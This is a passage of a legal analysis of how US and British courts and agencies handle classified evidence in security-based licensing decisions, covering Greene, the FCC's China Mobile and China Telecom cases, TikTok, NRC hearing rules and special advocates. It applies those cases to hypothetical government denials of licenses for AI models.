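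Chief Justice Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures a person and depends on findings of fact, "the evidence used to prove the Government's case must be disclosed to the individual". The Court held only that the Defense Department could not take away Greene's job through a procedure that withheld this evidence without explicit authorization from the President or Congress. Neither years of acquiescence nor congressional funding for part of the program was enough. Warren wanted elected officials to consider the procedure carefully and take responsibility for it. He did not decide whether the Constitution always requires disclosure. Justice Clark objected in dissent that nobody has a constitutional right to military secrets.

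In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court described Greene as a private contractor's employee working on private property. That description helps an AI developer, because the developer would be running its own business on its own computers. But Greene was an individual who lost his profession, and a court might have less sympathy for a company that lost one product.

Some statutes would satisfy *Greene* easily. Section 46111 and, for Pentagon suppliers, section 1327 describe how a judge should handle classified evidence. The terrorist designation statute lets a court consider classified information and makes no provision for showing it to the group, according to a D.C. Circuit opinion posted on FindLaw. An AI statute that merely allowed an agency to refuse licenses for dangerous models would be much weaker authority for relying on classified evidence. The June 2026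 executive order creates a classified benchmark but disclaims mandatory licensing, so it is hard to read as permission to refuse a license because of a secret score.

Courts have not enforced *Greene* strictly in recent security cases. In *Jifry*, Rogers did not discuss *Greene*, although the agencies had created the pilots' procedure by regulation. Fisher quoted Warren's principle in 2019, but used it to require disclosure of unclassified evidence. *Greene* is therefore most useful against an agency whose statute does not mention secret evidence, and it would help very little once Congress had clearly allowed such evidence.

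### Unseen accusations and deferential judges

The main objection to all these procedures is that people cannot rebut an accusation they have not seen. The Ninth Circuit warned in 1995 that hardly any other procedure would be as likely to lead to wrongful decisions. A judge's private reading is a poor substitute for a reply, because the judge does not know what the accused person knows. Judges also tend to defer to the government. Graber called review in this area "extremely deferential", and Pillard called it "highly deferential". The pilots, the charity and the travelers in *Kashem* and *Khalid* all lost their due process claims after judges had read the secret files. The ACLU, which represented the travelers in *Kashem*, said after the ruling that the government could now "hide behind overblown secrecy claims".

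These losses do not prove that the judges were careless, since the files may have been convincing. Private review worked in the 1995 case, where the judges compared the secret evidence with the accusation and found that it did not show what the government had claimed. It would have been much harder for them to detect false evidence that supported the accusation.

The low standard of proof makes this problem worse. Fisher upheld the No Fly List's standard of reasonable suspicion, under which the government can list people who are probably not threats. An applicant has little chance of disproving a suspicion without knowing what caused it. If an AI statute allowed the agency to refuse a license on suspicion alone, a detailed summary would be even more important.

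The government replies that disclosure can expose its sources and methods. In *Kashem*, it persuaded the court that more detail might reveal the names of cooperating witnesses, which could endanger them and make others less willing to help. Because reports often mix secret and harmless information, even a careful summary may reveal something secret. In *Jifry*, the TSA's deputy administrator added that it was important to err on the side of caution because harm would be very difficult to avert once a terrorist had control of an aircraft. An AI agency could make much the same argument about the release of a model's weights.

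The reply is persuasive when the evidence comes from informants or intercepted messages, but less so when it comes from a test the government ran itself. No informant is at risk if the agency tells a developer which version it tested, which safeguards were on and how often the model succeeded. Under *Kashem*, the agency would have to explain to the court why it could not at least summarize whatever else it withheld.

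## The FCC's Chinese carrier cases and TikTok: records that stand without secret evidence

The pilots in *Jifry* lost their licenses over evidence they never saw. An agency can largely avoid this problem if its unclassified evidence is strong enough to support the decision alone. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and internet carriers, took this approach when it refused an authorization to China Mobile USA in 2019 and revoked those of China Telecom Americas in 2021. In the TikTok litigation of 2024 and 2025, two courts likewise set aside the government's classified evidence and ruled on the public record.

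### The telecom authorization and Team Telecom

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids a carrier to operate a line without the FCC's authorization. The FCC has given all carriers blanket permission for domestic service, but it can withdraw that permission from any one of them. For international service, a carrier must apply and show that approval would serve the public interest. The international requirement is closer to an AI license than CFIUS clearance is, because the company may not start without permission.

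If an applicant has significant foreign owners, the FCC asks security officials for advice. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense, known informally as Team Telecom, carry out the review. President Trump made them a formal committee in April 2020. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), which refused a small California carrier, describes the current rules. The committee has 120 days for a first review and 90 more if standard conditions would not remove the risk. It can state that it has no objection, recommend approval with conditions or recommend denial. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for each application. The FCC defers to these officials on security but makes the final decision.

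The officials who hold the intelligence must therefore write a recommendation to a separate agency, and the company can read and answer the unclassified part. Ralls received no such document from CFIUS. An AI statute could divide the work the same way, with the NSA recommending and a civilian agency deciding.

### China Mobile: a refusal

China Mobile USA, an American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, applied for an international authorization in September 2011. Officials sent it several rounds of questions over the next year. In May 2015 they sent it a list of the factors they consider, and in June it proposed conditions it would accept. At a meeting in November 2016 they asked whether it would accept a narrower authorization. In July 2018 they recommended denial, the first time they had done so on national security and law enforcement grounds, according to an FCC news release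 (2019).

The public grounds concerned China Mobile's capabilities and who could control it. The agencies accepted that state ownership alone does not make a carrier dangerous. They pointed to China's record of espionage against the United States and to China Mobile's size, money and technical ability. The company answered that being an American subsidiary protected it from Chinese government control. Officials replied that any hostile foreign actor could then escape review by incorporating in Delaware. They also cited two Chinese companies, Pangang and Sinovel, that had resisted American criminal charges by disputing whether prosecutors could serve them through their American subsidiaries. China Mobile could look up both cases and contest what they proved.

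The government also filed a classified appendix. NTIA, the Commerce Department office that speaks for the executive branch in these cases, wrote in its 2018 *Reply of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that the appendix underscored the risks. But it added that the recommendation contained "sufficient unclassified evidence" to show that approval was not in the public interest. The draft decision that the FCC announced in April 2019 relied on the public record, and all five commissioners voted to deny the application on May 9.

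The government benefited from the applicant having the burden of proof. NTIA argued that China Mobile had to show both that its service would be in the public interest and that the security agencies did not deserve their usual deference. An agency with that advantage needs less evidence of its own. If an AI statute required developers to prove that a model was safe to release, the agency could refuse a license by pointing to gaps in the developer's safety case, and it might never need its classified tests.

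China Mobile had many chances to respond, but the process took almost eight years. An AI model would be obsolete long before then.

### China Telecom: a revocation

China Telecom Americas had held international authorizations since the early 2000s. In a 2007 Letter of Assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and Homeland Security, it promised to protect American customers' records. In April 2020 the security agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorizations.

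The FCC first ordered the company to show why the agency should not begin proceedings to revoke its authorizations. The company filed a 72-page brief with 15 exhibits. In December 2020 the FCC opened the proceedings and invited comments, and it received more than 150 from the public. The company filed another 62 pages of argument in March 2021. The FCC revoked the authorizations in November 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services they covered.

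In its FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021), the commission gave these public grounds:

- The Chinese government owned and controlled the company through its parents and could force it to comply with requests.
- The company could store, disrupt or misroute American communications, and the threat from China had grown since the FCC first let it in.
- Its conduct and its statements to officials showed that they could not trust it, so further conditions would not work.
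- It had broken two of the five promises in the 2007 letter.

The order also has nine paragraphs under the heading "Additional Evidence (Classified)". The commissioners wrote that this evidence supported the decision but was "not necessary" to it. That wording matters in court because it shows that the FCC considered the unclassified evidence sufficient. In the People's Mojahedin case, the judges could not tell whether the unclassified evidence alone would have been enough for the Secretary of State.

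It may also have avoided an argument under *Greene*, which requires explicit authority for a procedure that withholds the decisive evidence. To justify considering the classified file, the FCC cited its general power over its own procedure and an order it issued in 1978. The statute lets the FCC keep national defense secrets out of its published records, but that provision does not clearly permit the agency to use them against a company that cannot read them.

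The FCC required only that its case be more likely true than not, rejecting the company's request for "clear and convincing" proof. In practice, the company still had to do much of the persuading, as an applicant would. So did China Unicom Americas, whose authorizations the FCC revoked in 2022 because it had failed to dispel security concerns. A divided Ninth Circuit panel upheld that decision in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024).

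### Why written argument was enough

China Telecom wanted access to the government's evidence, live witnesses and a neutral judge. In the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), Judge Edwards held that neither the Constitution nor any statute, regulation or past FCC practice entitled the company to these procedures. Section 214 prescribes no procedure for revocation. The FCC had adopted rules in 2020 for deciding cases on paper when a written record is adequate to resolve the factual disputes, and it had revoked other carriers' authorizations that way.

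Edwards applied *Mathews* balancing. The company had a significant interest in keeping its authorizations, and the government's interest in national security was as strong as any. The decisive factor was that a live hearing would have added little. On appeal the company did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, that Chinese law required it to cooperate with the state on cybersecurity, or that it could monitor and misroute traffic. It also did not dispute that its American records were accessible from China, or that it had failed to tell the security agencies about two applications to the FCC. It disagreed about what these facts meant and what policy should follow. Cross-examination does little to settle such disagreements, and the company never explained what it would have done at a live hearing that it could not do in writing.

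The company also argued that section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act entitled it to a second chance. The government invoked the section's public safety exception, and Edwards noted that the company had no effective answer. Even if the section applied, he wrote, the FCC had asked more than once whether anything short of revocation would help. The company seemed to concede that nothing it did could satisfy officials whose concern was the Chinese government.

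An AI developer would often have a better case for a live hearing. Suppose the evaluators report that a model broke into a test network without help, but the developer believes a member of the testing team gave it a password. Questioning that person could resolve the factual dispute. If the two sides agree on what the model did but disagree on whether that makes it too dangerous to release, written expert reports would probably be enough. A developer that wants witnesses should name the disputed fact and the person who knows about it, which China Telecom did not do.

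Edwards upheld the revocation on the unclassified evidence alone. He rejected the complaint that the FCC was speculating. The agency did not have to wait for an attack, he reasoned, and officials in national security cases must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". The broken promises were also enough on their own to justify revocation.

The judges did read the classified file privately, because China Telecom had suggested that it might contain something in the company's favor. They found nothing. A similar search could help an AI developer if, for example, the NSA had run the same test twice and the model had passed once. Judges would recognize a passing score as helpful, but they could easily miss a subtle flaw in the test.

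### The fight over surveillance evidence

Some of the classified evidence came from electronic surveillance of China Telecom under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA. The act requires the government to notify a target before using such evidence against it, including in an agency proceeding. When the Justice Department gave notice in April 2020, China Telecom asked to see the material. In November the government petitioned the federal district court in Washington to rule that the surveillance was lawful.

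The Attorney General swore that disclosure would harm national security, which allowed the judge to review the material ex parte and in camera. The act still allows disclosure on two grounds. The judge may disclose material to the target if that is necessary to determine whether the surveillance was legal. If the surveillance was legal, the judge must still order disclosure "to the extent that due process requires". China Telecom sought disclosure on both grounds. In September 2021 the district court found the surveillance lawful and refused disclosure, and the FCC issued its revocation two months later.

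The company appealed, but the appeals court never decided whether the refusal was right. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), issued the same day as Edwards's opinion, Judge Henderson held that the dispute was moot because the court had upheld the revocation without the surveillance evidence. The panel vacated the district court's order and told it to dismiss the case. Henderson wrote that the court had decided the license case without "otherwise considering" the classified evidence. That is hard to reconcile with Edwards's account of searching it for helpful material, but she presumably meant that the judges had given it no weight against the company.

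The outcome was fair to China Telecom in one respect: the order against it no longer stands. But the company spent almost a year litigating over the evidence in the district court, lost its business anyway, and got no appellate ruling on what due process required. The next company to face surveillance evidence in a license proceeding will have to argue the due process question again. That company could be an AI developer, if the government had intercepted messages about the theft of its model's weights.

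### Dishonesty as public evidence

In *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023), the same three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the revocation of two more Chinese-owned carriers' authorizations and again found the procedure adequate. The FCC had found that the carriers were dangerous because of their owners and that they had proved themselves untrustworthy. The second ground was also present in China Telecom's case, and *Pacific Networks* adds weight to it.

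Untrustworthiness is a convenient ground for an agency with secret evidence, because the proof usually consists of the company's own letters and answers, which the company has already read and can explain. In July 2026 the FCC relied on this ground when it denied an authorization to Digitalsystem Technology, the California carrier. A Chinese citizen living in the United States owned 70 percent of the company. The security agencies reported that its answers had changed or conflicted about matters such as who could reach its American records from abroad. Digitalsystem replied that it was a small company with no experience of security reviews and that some early answers had been imprecise. It offered an independent security officer and unconditional inspections. The FCC decided that such measures work only with a company it can trust.

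An agency could similarly refuse an AI license solely because a developer told evaluators that a safeguard was always on and its logs showed otherwise. But an agency could abuse this ground. Almost any company that answers technical questions for two years will have to correct some of its answers, and an agency that wants to refuse for secret reasons can use those corrections as its public case. A fair procedure would let the company explain each discrepancy before the agency drew a conclusion from it. Digitalsystem had a month to respond to the recommendation, which came two years after the company applied.

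### TikTok: two courts leave the classified file aside

The TikTok litigation is the best-known example of judges declining to use classified evidence. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring American app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent, gave up control of the app's American operations. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment. The government replied that China could use the app to gather data on some 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they watched.

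The Justice Department gave the D.C. Circuit sworn declarations by national security officials, with full versions for the judges alone and redacted versions for everyone else. TikTok objected to the secret filing. In December 2024, the court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*, in an opinion by Judge Ginsburg that relied only on the public filings. The government had openly acknowledged that it lacked specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court still accepted the government's prediction of future manipulation, in part because officials had stated publicly that ByteDance and TikTok censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, though TikTok could not see any intelligence behind that statement.

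A weakness of this approach is that an unclassified declaration can still require readers to trust an official who has seen secret evidence. An AI agency could state in an unclassified document that government testing had found a model capable of attacking power grids, and the developer could read that conclusion but have no way to check it. For a record to stand on its own, the open part should include enough of the underlying facts for the company to dispute them.

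The Supreme Court affirmed on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing argument. Its unsigned opinion relied on the danger to Americans' data, and the Court explained in a footnote that it had based its analysis on the public record, without reference to the classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the judgment, was pleased that the Court had not considered evidence the government had withheld from TikTok and its lawyers. He wrote that efforts to bring secret evidence into court raise "obvious constitutional concerns" and quoted the passage from *Greene* on disclosure.

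A developer would cite Gorsuch's remarks, but Gorsuch was writing only for himself. The other justices did not explain why they left the classified file aside, and they did not hold that using it would have been unconstitutional. Lower courts that have approved secret evidence in cases like *Jifry* can still follow those precedents.

The TikTok courts were also reviewing a statute. No agency had refused TikTok a license, and the company was not arguing that an agency had withheld a file from it before deciding. The judges asked whether the public evidence justified what Congress had done. Members of the House committee that approved the bill 50 to 0 in March 2024 had first attended a classified hearing, and they were free to rely on what they heard there. An agency, by contrast, has to give reasons for denying a license, and a court will judge the denial by those reasons.

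The security agencies later used part of the TikTok file as public evidence against another company. In the Digitalsystem case, they supported their account of Chinese intelligence law by quoting the redacted version of a declaration that David Newman, a Justice Department official, had filed against TikTok. General information like this is easier to release and reuse than facts about a particular company or model, which are usually what the company most needs to see.

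### When the open evidence is thin

The open evidence in the carrier cases was unusually good. Ownership records and Chinese statutes were public, and the carriers had described their own networks to the FCC. The cases are a close analogy for denying an AI license over a foreign investor, where much of the evidence would be similar.

A denial based on what a model can do is much harder to support without secret evidence, because no public register lists a model's hacking skill. Without the score from a classified benchmark, the rest of the file may not support a denial. An agency that relied on the score would be in the same position as the TSA in *Jifry*.

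The agency could often create better open evidence. It could use the classified benchmark to decide which models need attention, then run a separate test with tasks it is willing to disclose, and base the denial on the second result. This takes time and uses up good test questions. It also fails if the only alarming result concerns a secret weakness in government networks. For most dangerous skills, though, evaluators should be able to write a comparable task that reveals nothing about the government's own systems.

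Another response to thin evidence is to stop requiring evidence about each company. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington policy institute, urged the FCC to act as a class against the Chinese companies on its list of security threats. It argued that the case-by-case method had won in court but left dangerous gaps because it depends on evidence specific to each firm. A comparable AI rule might refuse licenses to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government would no longer need secret evidence, but developers would lose the chance to show that their own models were safe.

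Courts may still accept a rather thin record. Edwards required only substantial evidence and deferred heavily on national security. Under that standard, an agency might win even if its public evidence would not persuade a neutral reader, and calling the record independently sufficient would then show little about how strong it was.

### Whether the secret evidence still had an effect

An official who has read an alarming intelligence report cannot forget it when reading the public file. The official may find an ambiguous answer suspicious or a proposed safeguard inadequate because of something the company does not know about. In the Digitalsystem order, the FCC wrote that it denied the application "solely" on the unclassified evidence, but 45 of the order's 101 numbered paragraphs are blank because they are classified. The commissioners may have devoted so much of the order to evidence they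 did not need because they wanted a second ground in case a court rejected the first, but the company cannot tell whether that was the reason.

The usual reply is the *Chenery* rule, which helped DJI by limiting the court to the agency's stated reasons. If those reasons are all public, the company has had a chance to answer everything the court will count against it. The government's lawyers cannot make up for a weak public case by giving the judge secret evidence. The rule therefore protects the company, and it gives an agency that wants to keep its secrets a strong incentive to assemble unclassified evidence.

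The rule limits the reasons an agency may defend in court, but it has little effect on how officials weighed the evidence beforehand. A court that defers to their judgment on the public record may be deferring to a judgment that the secret file helped to form. This hardly matters when the public facts are as one-sided as they were for China Telecom, because officials who had seen only those facts would probably have decided the same way. In a close case, the secret file could decide the outcome.

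An AI agency could reduce the problem by having staff who haven't seen the classified file first write a recommendation based only on the open record. If they recommended approval and the agency's leaders then refused the license, the company and the court would have good reason to doubt that the open evidence was enough to justify the refusal.

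## Closed hearings in US nuclear licensing and British courts

When an agency's public evidence is too weak to support a denial, the case depends on secret evidence. A judge may read it alone, as in *Jifry*, but two other systems let a lawyer argue against it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has rules that let an applicant's own lawyer read classified evidence after getting a security clearance. British courts use a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who represents a party in a closed hearing but may have almost no contact with that party after reading the secret material.

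### The NRC's rules for classified evidence

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to protect secrets in its hearings while impairing the parties' procedural rights as little as possible. The NRC implemented this requirement in Subpart I of its hearing rules, which dates from 1976. The current text, the eCFR's *Special Procedures Applicable to Adjudicatory Proceedings Involving Restricted Data*, covers ordinary classified information and "Restricted Data", a separate legal category that mostly concerns nuclear weapons and the material for making them.

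Every party must keep classified information out of the hearing if it can. If the NRC's staff expect to need it, they must file an unclassified notice. As far as secrecy permits, the notice gives the information's subject, its highest level of classification, its relevance, and the stage at which the staff will use it. Under a similar rule, an AI agency might tell a developer that it would rely on Secret-level results from a test of whether the model could break into industrial control systems. The TSA's notices to Jifry and Zarie gave no comparable details.

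A party with a clearance and its cleared lawyer may then read the classified evidence. The presiding officer can extend access to other cleared people the party needs to prepare its case, which for an AI developer could include an engineer. A party can also apply to see classified material that the staff have not put in evidence, if it shows that it may need it. A developer might use this to ask about earlier test runs that its model had passed. If a party has no clearance, the presiding officer may suspend the hearing for up to 100 days, or sometimes longer, while the party tries to get one.

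Anyone who introduces classified evidence must also give every party an unclassified statement of its contents, "as accurately and completely as possible". The presiding officer hears argument on whether the statement, perhaps with changes, can replace the original. If it can, the classified version leaves the record and everyone can read the evidence that remains. *Al Haramain* requires less, since an agency only has to consider writing a summary.

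If the statement is not an adequate substitute, the officer must explain why, and the classified evidence may stay in the record. When weighing that evidence, the officer and the Commission must consider that a party had no chance to rebut it, but they decide how much to discount it for that reason. The D.C. Circuit made no explicit discount of this kind in *Jifry*.

Subpart I does not expressly provide for closing the hearing room. A separate NRC rule makes hearings public unless the Commission orders otherwise, but the duty to protect classified information would in practice require the officer to exclude anyone without access to that information.

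Despite these rights, the Commission must refuse access unless it determines that access will not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the information came from another agency, that agency can veto access in writing. An AI regulator with the same rule could not show a developer's lawyer the results of the NSA's classified benchmark without the NSA's consent. Yet Subpart I does not stop the Commission from relying on evidence after another agency has vetoed access to it.

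In March, the NRC (2026) proposed revised hearing rules that would leave Subpart I almost unchanged and give a refused applicant fairly strong rights. Within 20 days of an order granting a hearing, the staff would have to disclose the documents behind their review and list those they were withholding, with enough detail for the applicant to contest each claim for withholding. The applicant could file testimony and rebuttal evidence, and would get an oral hearing unless all parties agreed to waive it. Normally only the presiding officer would question witnesses.

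The agency announced the final rule on October 30. It aims to finish most contested cases in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote on its *Up & Atom* blog that it expects the shorter deadlines to demand more work early in a case. Clearances make the deadlines harder to meet, because a 100-day suspension would take up more than half of a six-month hearing. The March proposal set no deadline for deciding a case about a denied application, which would leave more time for clearances but keep the applicant waiting.

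### The closed hearing refused at Diablo Canyon

These rules leave the NRC considerable discretion, as a citizens' group learned when it challenged a plan to store spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit told the NRC to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage site. The NRC staff chose attack scenarios, which were secret, partly from intelligence agencies' information. They concluded in 2007 that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to well under 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for American nuclear workers.

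The group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, suspected that the staff had left out an attack that would set fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing and contaminate a wide area. It could only infer this from the low radiation estimates, so it asked for a closed hearing where it could see the studies. The NRC ordered its staff to produce an index of the withheld documents and let the group dispute the reasons for withholding them, but would not show the group the documents. The group asked the NRC to reconsider. The plant owner opposed the request, and the NRC refused again.

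In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. Judge Thomas explained that the environmental statute requires an agency to consider a project's effects, but lets it withhold whatever the Freedom of Information Act exempts. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a hearing but doesn't specify what it must include. The NRC could therefore decide whether to hold a closed hearing, even if it had procedures for one and the group's lawyer and expert already held clearances.

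Thomas doubted the NRC's argument that litigating many possible attacks would be impracticable. But he accepted its judgment that a hearing would reveal secrets and that the risk outweighed the benefit, even with a protective order. The record also showed that the staff knew about the zirconium fire scenario and had assured the Commission that it did not change their conclusion. A cleared expert could have questioned the staff about the basis for that assurance.

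### When the applicant seeks access

A refused applicant would have a much stronger case than the Mothers for Peace. The group relied on the two statutes and made no due process claim in the Ninth Circuit. It was trying to stop someone else's project, and the NRC was not using the secret studies to take anything from it. A refused applicant can argue that the government is using secret evidence to deprive it of property, although a first-time applicant must still show a protected interest.

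An applicant could also rely more on Subpart I than the group did. Thomas noted that the group had not accused the NRC of breaking its own regulations. If the staff introduced a classified study to defend a denial, the rules would require notice, an unclassified statement and access for cleared lawyers, unless the security exception applied. Refusing access to a lawyer who already held the right clearance would be unusual, and the Commission would need to explain it much more carefully.

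Access would also help an applicant more than an outside group's expert, because the applicant knows its own plant or model. The government can reply that it may distrust the applicant itself. If intelligence suggests that a developer's investor works for a foreign service, showing the evidence to the developer's engineers could alert that service. The agency would then have a good reason to admit an outside lawyer but nobody from the company.

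### How the executive controls who has a lawyer

The right to use a cleared lawyer does little good if the government refuses to clear the lawyer. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court left clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval base that serviced Trident submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose part of it and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance, and he appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews federal dismissals.

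The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could not decide whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance. A clearance decision is a prediction of what a person might do with secrets, and he thought outsiders were poorly placed to second-guess it. He traced the power over clearances to the President's role as commander in chief, and added that courts are reluctant to intrude on it "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

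*Egan* was about an employee's own job, but the executive branch also decides whether an opposing lawyer gets a clearance. Even if an AI agency wrote generous access rules, a developer could lose the lawyer it wanted because that lawyer was denied a clearance. The developer could look for a lawyer who already had one, though this would be easier for a large company than for a start-up. The NRC also charges parties for the clearances.

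The government can also deny a cleared lawyer access to classified evidence for lacking a need to know. This happened to the Oregon charity from *Al Haramain* in a separate lawsuit over government surveillance. By 2009 the government had found two of the charity's lawyers suitable for top-secret clearances, but the NSA's director refused them access because he thought they had no need to know, even though the judge had already ruled that they did.

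Cleared experts may be harder to find than cleared lawyers. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The engineer who built a safeguard might therefore not be allowed to see the evidence that it failed.

Officials could also use clearances to punish a law firm. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move to suspend the clearances of anyone at Perkins Coie, citing among other things the firm's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. A federal judge struck down the order in May as unconstitutional retaliation, and the government appealed. *Egan* supports a judgment about one person's clearance more strongly than it supports suspending a whole firm's. But a developer in a license dispute may need its lawyer within weeks, and could lose the case before a court restored the lawyer's access.

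### What a British special advocate does

Britain avoids part of this problem by keeping a group of lawyers who already have clearances. Special advocates first appeared in deportation cases in the late 1990s. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not extend closed procedures to ordinary damages claims without authority from Parliament. Parliament supplied it in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which covers most civil cases, including challenges to government decisions. A case normally proceeds like this:

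1. The government asks the court to allow a closed material procedure. The judge must find that the case would otherwise require a party to disclose material that would damage national security, and that closed hearings are in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice.
2. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate for the excluded party. The advocate represents that party's interests but is not responsible to it, so the party cannot give binding instructions as it could to its own lawyer.
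3. Until the advocate receives the secret material, the two can talk freely. The party can explain its business and suggest what the government may have misunderstood.
4. After that, the advocate may not communicate with the party about the case without the court's permission, and the government can object to a request for permission. The party's lawyers may still write to the advocate, who may do no more than acknowledge the letter.
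5. The advocate argues that the government should disclose or summarize more of the material. The judge must allow the government to withhold anything whose disclosure would damage national security, even if it is important to the party's case, but must consider ordering a summary.
6. At the closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses, present evidence and make arguments. The party, its own lawyers and the public are absent.
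7. The judge gives an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the party cannot read.

An American lawyer who reads classified evidence under Subpart I still represents the client and can keep discussing the case with them, as long as the lawyer reveals no secrets. For example, a lawyer who has read that a model passed a test only on its ninth attempt could still ask the client general questions about repeated testing. A British special advocate would need permission to ask even those questions after reading the same evidence. The British restriction prevents accidental hints, but it considerably limits the advocate's understanding of the case.

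### How much the party must know

A special advocate can do little for someone who does not know what they are accused of. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a terrorism suspect under a control order must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. Control orders restricted suspects' movements and contacts without a criminal trial. The judges were following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights earlier that year.

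The government may still hide its sources and the details of its evidence. But if it discloses only general assertions, and its case rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however convincing that material is. Lord Hoffmann thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, and he agreed only because Britain was bound by it. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's order instead of making the disclosure.

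The rule in *AF (No 3)* is stricter than the one in *Kashem*, where a man who had been to Yemen lost after receiving a single vague sentence. Under *AF (No 3)*, a court would have asked whether he knew enough to answer the allegation. If he did not, the government would have had to tell him more or drop the allegation.

The minimum disclosure rule does not apply to every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer claimed discrimination after he lost his security clearance because police had arrested two of his relatives over a suspected plot against airliners. The UK Supreme Court held that he was not automatically entitled to the minimum disclosure, because he was seeking compensation and the government was not restricting his liberty. British courts have also declined to apply the rule to deportation, because the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human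 Rights does not cover deportation proceedings.

A business can sometimes rely on the right to know the essential allegations against it. In 2009 the British Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear program. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the bank had to have enough information to deny the essential allegations and, as far as possible, to refute them. An AI developer barred from selling its main product would compare itself to the bank. The government would reply that refusing a license, at least for an unreleased model, is more like withdrawing a security clearance, because it withholds permission without freezing existing business.

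### A Russian-owned broadband company

A British forced sale closely resembles *Ralls*. LetterOne, an investment group based in Luxembourg, owned all of Upp, a small company building a fiber broadband network in East Anglia. On December 19, 2022, a minister ordered LetterOne's subsidiary L1T FM Holdings to sell Upp on national security grounds (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *L1T FM Holdings UK Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). Russian oligarchs had founded LetterOne and ultimately owned it, according to *Rory Phillips KC and Emmanuel Sheppard successful in defending first judicial review*, a note from 3VB, the barristers' chambers that represented the government.

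The minister acted under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act requires government approval before purchases in certain sectors, including artificial intelligence, can close. This approval works much like a license to buy a company.

LetterOne challenged the order in the High Court. In *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024), Judge Farbey considered some of the material in closed form and rejected LetterOne's claims, including its complaint of procedural unfairness. According to a summary by the legal database CaseMine, she reached her conclusions on the open evidence and indicated that the closed material supported them. The FCC had described its classified evidence against China Telecom in much the same way. The open evidence was enough, which is reassuring, but LetterOne could not check whether the closed material supported the ruling.

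LetterOne got permission to appeal on only one point, whether the government owed it compensation beyond the proceeds of the sale. In the appeal, *L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), neither side relied on the closed material and the judges did not look at it. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim for full market value in November 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*, the ruling leaves investors at risk of significant losses from a forced sale.

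As with the Chinese carriers, the analogy fits best when an AI license is denied because of a suspect owner. A special advocate can challenge a prediction about what owners might do by questioning the quality of the intelligence, but challenging a model's hacking score requires technical knowledge that few barristers have.

### The special advocates' objections

Some of the strongest critics of closed hearings in British courts are the special advocates who work in them. In 2011, 57 of them opposed a government proposal to extend the hearings to civil claims. They said the procedure was inherently unfair and that there was no compelling reason to extend it. They objected above all to the ban on discussing the case with the excluded party after reading the secret material. They could ask for permission but seldom did, partly because a request could show the government how they planned to argue.

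They also said they had little practical ability to call their own witnesses, and that the government often disclosed material late. They had no independent experts to help them challenge its claims about what was too dangerous to reveal. These complaints would be serious in an AI case, because a lawyer without help from a security-cleared engineer could easily miss a flaw in a hacking test.

The government replied that the alternative could be worse. Under the older British rule, neither side could use secret evidence. Ministers said this forced them to settle claims they might have won, and pointed to the payments Britain agreed in 2010 to make to former Guantánamo Bay detainees. Supporters could also cite the case of a Libyan known as M, whom Britain had detained without trial as a suspected terrorist. He won his release in 2004 after special advocates challenged the secret case against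 him, and Lord Woolf, then the Lord Chief Justice, wrote that such advocates could help detainees get justice.

M's case is good evidence that an advocate can find weaknesses in a secret file. But the government has also asked for closed hearings that proved pointless. In 2013, at the government's request, the UK Supreme Court sat in closed session for the first time to read a secret judgment about Bank Mellat. The judges found that it made no difference to the appeal. The bank won, partly because the Treasury had not heard from the bank before acting. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the 2013 Act for the government in 2022 and recommended better support for special advocates.

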